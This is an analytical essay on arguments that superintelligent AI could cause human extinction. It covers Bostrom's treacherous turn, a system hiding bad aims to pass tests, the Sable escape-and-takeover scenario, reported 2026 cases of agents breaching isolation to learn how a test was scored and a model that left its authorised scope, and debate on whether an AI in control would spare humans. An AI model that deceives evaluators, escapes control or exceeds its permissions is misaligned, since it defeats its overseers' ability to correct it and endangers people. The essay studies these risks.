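How high *p* can go depends partly on whether a superintelligence has rivals. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the 2014 argument relies on the possibility, which Bostrom had already raised in 2003, that the first superintelligence would have none. All the doubts about an intelligence explosion also apply to this premise.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, admired Bostrom's book but thought it hardly settled this question, and he collected three doubts. Robin Hanson added to his case against a sudden takeover that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology makes it improve faster, which matters because Bostrom's explosion depends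 on growing effort producing faster progress. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI might hit a wall because some problems grow exponentially harder. Machines might then become as clever as people and know far more, without becoming vastly cleverer. (Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning of the danger.)

Bostrom's account of convergence also becomes less certain if there are many systems. He wrote that a late starter might find everything worth having already taken. He admitted that people don't fully understand the strategic problems facing an agent that is unsure whether it has powerful rivals. Such an agent might do best by keeping agreements, as states and companies often do.

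But competition among AI systems protects people only if at least some of the strong systems are on their side, or if the systems can't cooperate against them. This was speculation for most of the argument's history, but in 2026 a large group of agents provided some evidence.

### What good behaviour would prove

Testing might not catch the problem, even if developers run the system in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom tells a story about how this could happen. Driverless vehicles and military drones cause some accidents, engineers respond by making them more intelligent, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude from good data that more intelligent AI is safer. Then a team builds a general AI, tests it carefully, sees its behaviour improve as it becomes more intelligent,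 and releases it.

In what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, a system with bad aims cooperates while it is weak, then openly pursues its real goal once it is too strong to stop. If people can correct or delete a system that shows bad aims, a system with bad aims and enough understanding of its position has the same reason to behave well as a system with good aims.

It might do this in ways that are hard to foresee. Bostrom suggested that a system could let its developers shut it down if it expected them to build another with the same goal. It might even malfunction deliberately to give them a false insight, so that they would trust the next system more.

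A treacherous turn can begin without deception. In another of Bostrom's examples, a system has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, and it gets better at helping. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. The earlier tests accurately measured what the system did with the options it had at the time, but its greater ability later gave it a new one.

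Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this reasoning seems to leave no way to show that a system is safe, however much evidence there is, because we would expect good behaviour from safe and dangerous systems alike. A dangerous superintelligence could already exist and be hiding its abilities. The blog adds that someone who reasons as carefully about probability as Bostrom does ought to become less worried as reassuring evidence accumulates, but that this point is missing from the chapter.

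To see how far this objection goes, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system has bad aims, that a system with good aims always passes a certain test, and that one with bad aims passes it 10% of the time. A single pass lowers the chance of bad aims to about 9%, and passing a few more independent tests would make it negligible. But if a system with bad aims can always tell that it is being tested, it always passes, and the chance stays at 50% however often the developers repeat the test. If half of the possible systems with bad aims could tell, one pass would lower the chance to about 35%, and a thousand more would not bring it below 33%.

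So repeating a test that the system may have recognised adds very little evidence, but developers could still learn something by disguising the tests, examining the system's internal workings, or studying weaker systems that are not yet good at recognising tests. The objection is fair against anyone who treats the treacherous turn as a reason to ignore all reassuring evidence, but it doesn't show that good behaviour in ordinary testing is enough to establish that a system is safe.

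### From "could" to "by default"

The premises so far don't quite establish that extinction is the default. In the passage that Philosophical Disquisitions quotes, the first superintelligence "may" have the power to shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike any human's, and "would likely" have reasons to acquire unlimited resources. It follows that it could have the power and the reason to do things that would kill everyone. Brundage summarises Bostrom's view as a stronger claim, that the default outcome is *likely* to be catastrophic. That claim needs the further premise that ordinary development would usually produce a system with dangerous goals.

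Bostrom supported this in his 2012 paper by arguing that a superintelligence that cared about human welfare might be possible, but one that cared only about the digits of pi was no less possible and probably easier to build. This was reasonable when people expected programmers to write the goal down, because "calculate pi" takes one line of code and nobody knows how to write a definition of human welfare. Brundage repeats an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" puts everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

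Language models have reversed this comparison. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, and even a fairly weak one can explain what is wrong with the concrete coffins. Getting one to care about nothing except the digits of pi would be strange and difficult. Some critics therefore argue that trained models absorb human values along with human language, so ordinary development naturally produces a system that is at least roughly decent.

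To predict what people write, a model has to learn a lot about human values, but it also has to learn about cruelty, fraud and fanaticism. By the orthogonality thesis, it can know what people value without pursuing it, as a good con man does. The critics make a better point when they argue that if a system already has a detailed idea of what people mean by harm, training only needs to connect its behaviour to that idea, which should be much easier than building the idea from nothing. It was already in dispute in 2006 whether training makes that connection or one that only looks the same in training.

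In that year's chapter Yudkowsky criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then reward more powerful machines for producing it. Yudkowsky asked what would stop such a machine from filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. During development it could get its reward only by pleasing people, so it would seem to be working perfectly. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for training by reward, with one particular kind of neural network.

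Hibbard was right that the two are different, but developers later combined them. Companies now commonly train a neural network to predict which answers people will prefer, then reward a language model for answers that score well. The models became much more helpful, but they also learned to flatter their users, because people tend to prefer flattering answers. This is a mild version of the failure Yudkowsky described, but unlike in his story, developers could see it and work on it.

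### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares rebuilt the argument around training in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Jakub Kraus (2025) gives a detailed account of the book in a critical review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The book's thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This claim is conditional, so it allows for a safe superintelligence built by a quite different method, and for survival if nobody builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

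They describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up a structure containing billions of numbers, and an automatic process adjusts them over several months until the system predicts text and completes tasks well. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can tell from them what the system will do. They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

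They then argue that training for success tends to produce something like wanting, in a thin sense that doesn't require feelings. A chess program defends its queen, sets traps and takes advantage of mistakes, so it is useful to describe it as wanting to win. In the same way, they argue, a system that companies train to complete difficult tasks in the world will learn to keep going, get round obstacles and steer towards results. Omohundro had expected systems to become goal-directed by redesigning themselves, but on this account ordinary commercial training is enough.

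The most important step in the argument is that a system may end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. The main example is evolution, which favoured humans who survived and had children. People love ice cream because a taste for sugar and fat helped their ancestors survive, but now that supermarkets make both easy to get, the same taste makes people ill. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might give it odd preferences that produce helpful behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it has more options. A superintelligence with such preferences would have little reason to keep people around.

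This improves on the 2014 argument in two ways. It no longer relies on a machine taking a foolish instruction too literally, because a system given a sensible instruction may still end up with another aim. It also gives a reason to expect bad goals from ordinary development, whereas the orthogonality thesis showed only that they were possible. But the whole argument now depends on a claim about training, and much of the support for that claim is an analogy with evolution.

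Kraus thinks the analogy is shaky. Nobody supervised evolution. No engineer could pause it, see how humans were turning out, add test cases and make changes, and nobody needed to sell the result or comply with the law. These differences affect whether a mismatch between reward and aim would last. Evolution also had very little control over what people learned during their lives, whereas developers can train a model directly on its behaviour in millions of situations. The example does show that selecting for a result can produce a mind that pursues something else, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when somebody is watching and making corrections.

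Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there would be no second try. They compare the problem to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers against intelligent attackers, where mistakes can be impossible to correct or can escalate too fast for anyone to respond. Kraus replies that they give no clear reason to expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and the first one strong enough that a mistake would be irreversible. If ability grows smoothly, each generation of systems might help make the next one safe.

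Kraus puts most of his hope in this use of AI systems for alignment research. The book argues that a system able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and its online supplement claims that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls this rather bold. It does seem too strong, since checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it, and people can test a method on small models before relying on it. The objection is stronger against methods that matter only once a system is superhuman, because people couldn't test those on weaker systems first.

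### Winning, and being noticed

Yudkowsky and Soares are also confident that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity, which they compare to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, improves itself to superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus points out that each obstacle Sable gets past is also an opportunity to stop it. Better security at AI companies would make the theft harder, and better security at biological laboratories would make the pandemic harder to start. Cheap AI systems could continuously monitor the powerful ones for signs of trouble.

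These measures would be most useful against a system only somewhat more capable than people. They do little to refute the claim about a superintelligence, which would be better at finding gaps in the defences than people are at closing them. But Sable isn't a superintelligence when the story begins, and it has to survive until it becomes one. The story works only if the early system is strong enough to escape and humanity is unlucky in every way that matters.

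Kraus finds the people in the story harder to believe than the machine. In it, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have passed no meaningful regulation, and intelligence agencies that detect Sable's attacks blame human hackers. He expects visible disruption before superintelligence arrives, followed by public alarm and a political response. A default outcome includes people's ordinary reactions to trouble, so a forecast in which they hardly react isn't obviously a forecast of the default.

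*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), gives a reason to expect a weaker reaction than Kraus expects. A country that believes the first superintelligence will bring global dominance has a motive to cut back on safety work and regulation, because a rival may not wait. They note that the Trump administration has promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. In their view, a race adds the danger of losing control of the machines to the familiar dangers of being overtaken and of starting a war. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so governments could still change the choices that create this pressure.

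### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

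This looks much like a convergent subgoal. Nobody had asked the agents to find out how they were scored, but knowing this would help with almost any test, and they treated the limits on their behaviour as obstacles. Omohundro had described a chess robot that finds it easier to increase its recorded number of wins than to play chess. Agents interested in how a test is scored could end up taking the same shortcut. The incident also counts against the hope that many AI systems would automatically keep each other in check, since these agents cooperated across the barriers between them.

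The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what they had been told to do, and a system doing office work might behave differently. Trying to find out how a test is scored is also very different from trying to control the world. And because this was an incident rather than an experiment, it shows that such behavior can happen, but not how often it would happen under other conditions or with other training.

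Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. This went better than the story of Sable, in which nobody ever suspects an AI. But a week is a long time for a company not to know what its own systems have done, and these agents were much less capable than a superintelligence would be.

The other case involved an unreleased model. In September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This supports the premise about training. A leading company wanted a model that kept to its instructions and had strong commercial reasons to produce one, but did not manage it in time for the planned release.

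The same case supports people who rely on correction in stages, because the tests found the fault and the company abandoned a planned release over it. But the tests were informative because the model behaved badly in them, and a system that could recognise a test and had a reason to pass would not have given itself away so easily. Finding this fault in GPT-6.1 Astra does not show that the same tests would find one in such a system. The tests might still reveal bad aims if models develop those aims before the ability to hide them, since developers would then see the aims in weaker models first. If the two develop together, the models that fail openly could be followed by one that has bad aims and passes.

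## From 2021: putting probabilities on the argument

The argument that extinction is the default has several uncertain steps, and words like "could" and "likely" don't show how much doubt remains at the end. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave each step a probability. He multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

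His argument concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Such systems need not be superintelligent, since they could be worse than people at many other tasks. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

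| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
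| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith thought ordinary testing would expose many faults, and training that strongly penalised visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also thought a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was still very far from the end of human control. But a world where things had got that bad would be in serious trouble, so he set the second figure not far below 50%. Raising both figures from 40% to 60% would raise the total from 5% to almost 12%.

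This estimate is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction. It also accounts for the chance that such systems will not be affordable by 2070. If they are affordable by then, the estimate rises to about 8%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but did not give new probabilities for the premises. He had already warned that the numbers were unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

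### Whether many steps make the answer too small

One objection to this method is that it invites what Yudkowsky calls the Multiple Stage Fallacy. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to push the product down. Ten premises at 90% multiply to about 35%. If each deserved 99%, the product should have been about 90%.

It's also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To judge the fifth premise, a reader has to picture a world in which companies deployed dangerous systems, probably after several warnings, and lost control of them, causing enormous damage. People in that world have handled AI worse than we might have hoped, which makes a further failure more likely, and a reader who forgets this will give too low a figure.

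Finally, the conclusion can come true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted this and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases.

He replied that using fewer premises can also mislead, because some outcomes depend on many conditions and a short list can hide this. He also redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. When he reworded it to ask for the chance that humanity would be fine, he got about 95%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Asking people who had never seen them would be a better one.

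### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask how humanity might survive. They describe four safeguards, any one of which would be enough, and argue that optimists should say which one they are relying on. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population suffers a drastic and lasting fall, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their private lives.

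The first safeguard is that the science proves too hard for anyone ever to build an extremely powerful system. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI may help to improve AI, and that even roughly human-level systems could be dangerous if millions of them ran much of the economy and its weapons. Developers may run short of human writing to train on, but that is a better reason to expect slow progress over decades than to expect none for thousands of years.

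Humanity could instead ban the research. But governments don't agree that the danger is real, each has a lot to gain by continuing, and people will find AI harder to give up as they come to depend on it. A serious accident might change minds, as the Hindenburg disaster helped end the use of airships. People would have to see, though, that AI had caused the accident and that no simple repair would prevent another.

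Cappelen and colleagues therefore suggest that preventing accidents may make a ban on AI development less likely. They imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one avoids its direct harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But they think campaigners should be ready to use an accident or near miss to build support for a ban.

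A third possibility is that powerful systems have no reason to destroy people. Alignment wouldn't have to make them kind. They might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. But AI companies want machines that work for them, so if the first superintelligence flew away without hurting anyone, its makers would try to build one that stayed. Systems that stayed would compete with people for resources and might resist human control. Rory Svarc defends this route to survival, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that they doubt humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

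The last safeguard is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system planning to destroy them. Every method depends on something that can fail, such as a human inspector or an off switch. AI could help make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when new abilities get ahead of the protections. They also expect that developers with a perfectly controlled system would be tempted to give up a little control in return for much more power.

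Much of the difficulty comes from their time span of a few thousand years. A ban or an off switch might well last fifty years and still be almost certain to fail within three thousand. Each safeguard is therefore more likely to hold through this century than their discussion suggests.

The chance of destruction is the chance that all four safeguards fail:

- If each has a 50% chance of failing, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.
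- If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%.
- If each has a 10% chance of failing, it is one in ten thousand.

Destruction is 6,561 times as likely on the most pessimistic of these views as on the most optimistic. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give this as the ratio between the chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and so differ by a factor of about three. The mistake doesn't affect their main point. Even someone who gives an 80% chance that the science or a ban will stop powerful AI needs to be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get the risk down to 5%.

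This calculation is more like Carlsmith's than it looks, because both multiply the probabilities of conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe. A permanent scientific barrier, for example, would make Carlsmith's first premise false. The objection about many steps therefore still applies. Someone who listed eight safeguards instead of four, and again gave each a 50% chance of failing, would get 0.4% instead of 6%.

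### When safeguards fail together

These multiplications are correct only if each figure is the chance that a safeguard fails *given that the earlier ones already have*. Cappelen and colleagues define their figures this way, but the condition is easy to forget when choosing the numbers. The failures could well have a common cause. For example, an intense race between countries would make a ban less likely, leave less time for alignment research and encourage companies to cut back on oversight.

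Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world turns out to be careless, in which case each safeguard fails 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it turns out to be careful, in which case each fails 10% of the time. Taken alone, each safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing. But the chance that all four fail is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33,

which is more than five times the 6% that comes from treating the failures as independent. Once one safeguard has failed, the world is probably a careless one, so the chance that the next fails rises from 50% to 82%. In the extreme case, where the safeguards always fail or hold together, having four is no better than having one, and the risk is 50%.

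The connection can also lower the risk. If a failure of oversight causes a frightening but limited accident, politicians could pass a ban they had previously rejected, and the true figure would then be below 6%. Which effect is stronger depends on whether people get a warning they can survive, so the dispute over correction in stages matters here too.

### What researchers and forecasters say

Katja Grace has led four rounds of a large survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to her account in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 round collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026.

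The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, because some people gave much higher figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

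AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Roughly 760 of these researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Whether half the field agrees depends on the views of the great majority who didn't reply. People who worry about AI may have been keener to fill in the survey, but the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts used to find people.

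Wording can also change the answers a great deal. In the same survey, the forecast year for a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for automating every occupation it was 2098. The extinction question seems less sensitive to wording, since the mean across its three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. The change from 38% to 51% should not be treated as a trend, because only the earlier question assumed that AI could already outperform humans at every task.

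Superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions about world events, have been much less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for superforecasters and subject experts. The median superforecaster gave about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert about 3%. The organisers counted a fall to below 5,000 people as extinction. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for being persuasive, but the two groups' estimates barely moved closer.

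The superforecasters' record is a good reason to take them seriously, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years and mostly had precedents. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, much earlier than they expected, and their error was larger than the experts'. That counts against their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but it's weaker evidence about what a very capable system would do.

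In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. A catastrophe on that scale would be the worst in history, but it could still leave more than seven billion people alive. A Bloomberg article from September 2026, which Insider.gr published in Greek, discusses this work and concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high.

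Other estimates cover far smaller disasters. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports on a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. Hurricane Katrina was costly enough to meet the financial threshold. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. People with very different estimates of the risk could share that opinion about policy.

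### Public warnings from 2023 to 2026

The best-known warning, a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gives no probability. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. A signatory could think the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%, so the statement shows little more than that many experts considered extinction a serious possibility.

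Scher and colleagues quote two estimates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means that everyone dies.

Such estimates became front-page news on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Klainerman, who says Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views within days, compares confident predictions of extinction to irresponsible forecasts that mathematics will end as a human profession.

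Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded by putting the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports his estimate and says that Nate Soares called extinction the most likely outcome. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yudkowsky declined to give a percentage.

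Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents this as support for Coxon. But Christiano was talking about loss of control, not extinction, and gave no figure.

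Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. She has a point about the headline numbers. Humanity would probably survive this decade whether the chance of extinction was 10% or 0.1%, so its survival would be little evidence of which figure was right. But the steps behind an estimate are easier to test. Researchers can check whether training produces the aims it rewards, and a trillion dollars of damage by AI systems seeking power would be obvious.

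### Why the figures can't be averaged

Many of these estimates are close to 10%, but they are answers to different questions.

| Source | Outcome | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, with catastrophic results | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| Researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10% |
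| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median about 0.4% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median about 3% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without further safeguards | Five years | 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | Over 10% |

Carlsmith's later estimate and Hubinger's are both "over 10%", but Hubinger's is far more pessimistic because it covers a much shorter period and counts only outcomes in which everybody dies. A constant risk of 10% a decade would reach about 37% by 2070, but there's no reason to assume that the risk is constant. It might be concentrated in the few years when people first build superintelligence, so we can't convert an estimate for one period into an estimate for another without a view about when that will happen.

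Two people can also give the same figure for different reasons. One might think there is only a 10% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this decade, but that it would certainly kill everyone. Another might be sure that someone will build one this decade, but think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Both would put the overall risk at 10%, but if asked for the risk once a superintelligence is built, the first would say 100% and the second 10%.

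Even if the estimates all answered the same question, they would not be independent. Many of these people have read the same books and argued with each other for years, and some chose their jobs because they were worried about AI. Averaging their estimates would partly cancel out the errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors they all share.

An estimate of 10% contradicts the claim that extinction is inevitable, but extinction could still be the default outcome, because the estimate includes the chance that people take steps to prevent it. Only the MIT estimate in the table is for a case where people add no further safeguards, and it concerns a far smaller disaster.

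## From 2022: whether AI in control would kill everyone

Many estimates of the risk from AI count permanent loss of human power together with extinction, so they don't show how likely people would be to survive a takeover by misaligned AI. Nate Soares, who expects extinction, told Scripps News that he meant it literally, down to "the last human drawing the last breath". Other researchers who fear a takeover think that many people, perhaps most, would survive it.

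Some writers group death on a vast scale with extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes events that kill "all or almost all" humans and presents them as avoidable. An event that killed 99.99% of the world's population would count as killing "almost all" humans, but it would leave more than 800,000 people alive.

### Why an AI in control might kill people

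In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill everyone. He repeats Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

Such a system might kill people to remove a threat, since humans who have built one superintelligence could build another that might be able to challenge it. Soares thinks it would be easier to get rid of people than to watch them forever. A commenter on his post replied that even several superintelligent guards for each human would use few resources compared with feeding that human. Paul Christiano, who also replied, thinks this motive matters mainly for weaker systems. A system that has only just won may find it hard to be sure of its position while people are alive, whereas a very powerful one could protect itself with much less than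 a trillionth of its resources. The weaker systems, which have the most reason to kill people for safety, are therefore also the least able to kill everyone.

An indifferent system might also use up what people live on. Soares mentions that it could burn plants and animals as fuel, and could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving Earth to freeze. He recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. If so, all life on Earth holds only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.0004 seconds, but the system could take both. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says that using up the energy on Earth's surface would let an AI start colonising the universe slightly earlier.

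Christiano finds it more plausible that people would die as a side effect of industry, which could ruin the climate long before anything enclosed the Sun. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If power use doubled every two weeks, like the economy in Hanson's forecast, the waste heat would match the sunlight after about 25 weeks and warm the planet by roughly 50 °C. The system could cause this without intending to harm people, or avoid it by building more slowly or moving its industry into space.

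### The price of a little sunlight

People who expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone often say that the solar system is large and Earth is a tiny part of it. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere of area 4π*d*², where *d* is the distance from the Sun, and a planet of radius *R* blocks a disc of area π*R*². Earth's share of the Sun's output is therefore

*R*² / (4*d*²).

With a radius of 6,371 km and a distance of 149.6 million km, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

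Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts the figure but denies that it is a reason to expect Earth to be spared. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is about $77. He could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. A system that collected all the Sun's output would likewise do slightly worse if it left a gap for Earth, and it would need a reason to accept even that slight loss.

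Yudkowsky also considers whether people could pay for their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours for each. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours. This shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the other country's land. Cars made many horses worth less than the hay they ate, and a superintelligence could probably produce more with Earth's sunlight than humans could offer in exchange for it.

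Yudkowsky's argument depends on at least one system wanting all the sunlight. He expects companies to build such systems because tenacious ones are better at hard problems. In a 2024 hacking test, the program that OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to attack failed to start because of a fault. The model found a way to start it and got the answer from it. This is evidence that training can make a system persistent at a task, but such a system need not want unlimited amounts of anything. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy system might build a tireless one to do its work, since that could take the least effort.

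He grants that keeping people alive would be easy for a system that wanted to. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing their food from sunlight would take much more than this, because crops waste most of the light.)

The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let *k* be the share of its resources that a system would lose by keeping people alive, and *v* the largest share it would be willing to give up to do so. It spares them if

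*v* > *k*.

Yudkowsky argues that if *v* is zero, no *k* is small enough. Christiano answers that *k* is so small that *v* barely needs to be above zero.

Christiano puts *k* between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of the system's loss would come from delay, because keeping Earth livable would slow its expansion, he estimates by about a month. If the system could otherwise use its resources for ten billion years, a lost month is one part in 120 billion. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and he points out that humanity would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

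### Where a small reason might come from

Christiano thinks there are many ways for a mind to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Preferences form messily, and an AI system learns from human writing and interacts with humans throughout its training. He could see the chance that a system cares at least a little being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

Yudkowsky thinks that getting a system to care a tiny amount about people is about as hard as getting it to care completely. He compares it to building a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time and an old operating system the rest, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to build in a little kindness because a lot is too difficult, but it is less convincing against Christiano, who expects a little concern for people to turn up by accident among many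 other preferences.

But an accidental preference would also have to be for the right thing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that a system would care a little about "something kinda like humans". It might then replace people with an improved version, much as someone who loves nature might want to redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. Soares would count that replacement as killing everybody.

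A system that doesn't care about people might still expect to gain by sparing them. Aliens that it met later might reward it for having kept humans alive, or trust it less for having killed them. The system might also suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who wanted to see how it treated people. Christiano suggests that humans could create this incentive themselves by simulating AI systems that wrongly believe they have won and rewarding the ones that behave kindly. Such bargains are a form of acausal trade, in which the parties never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other would do.

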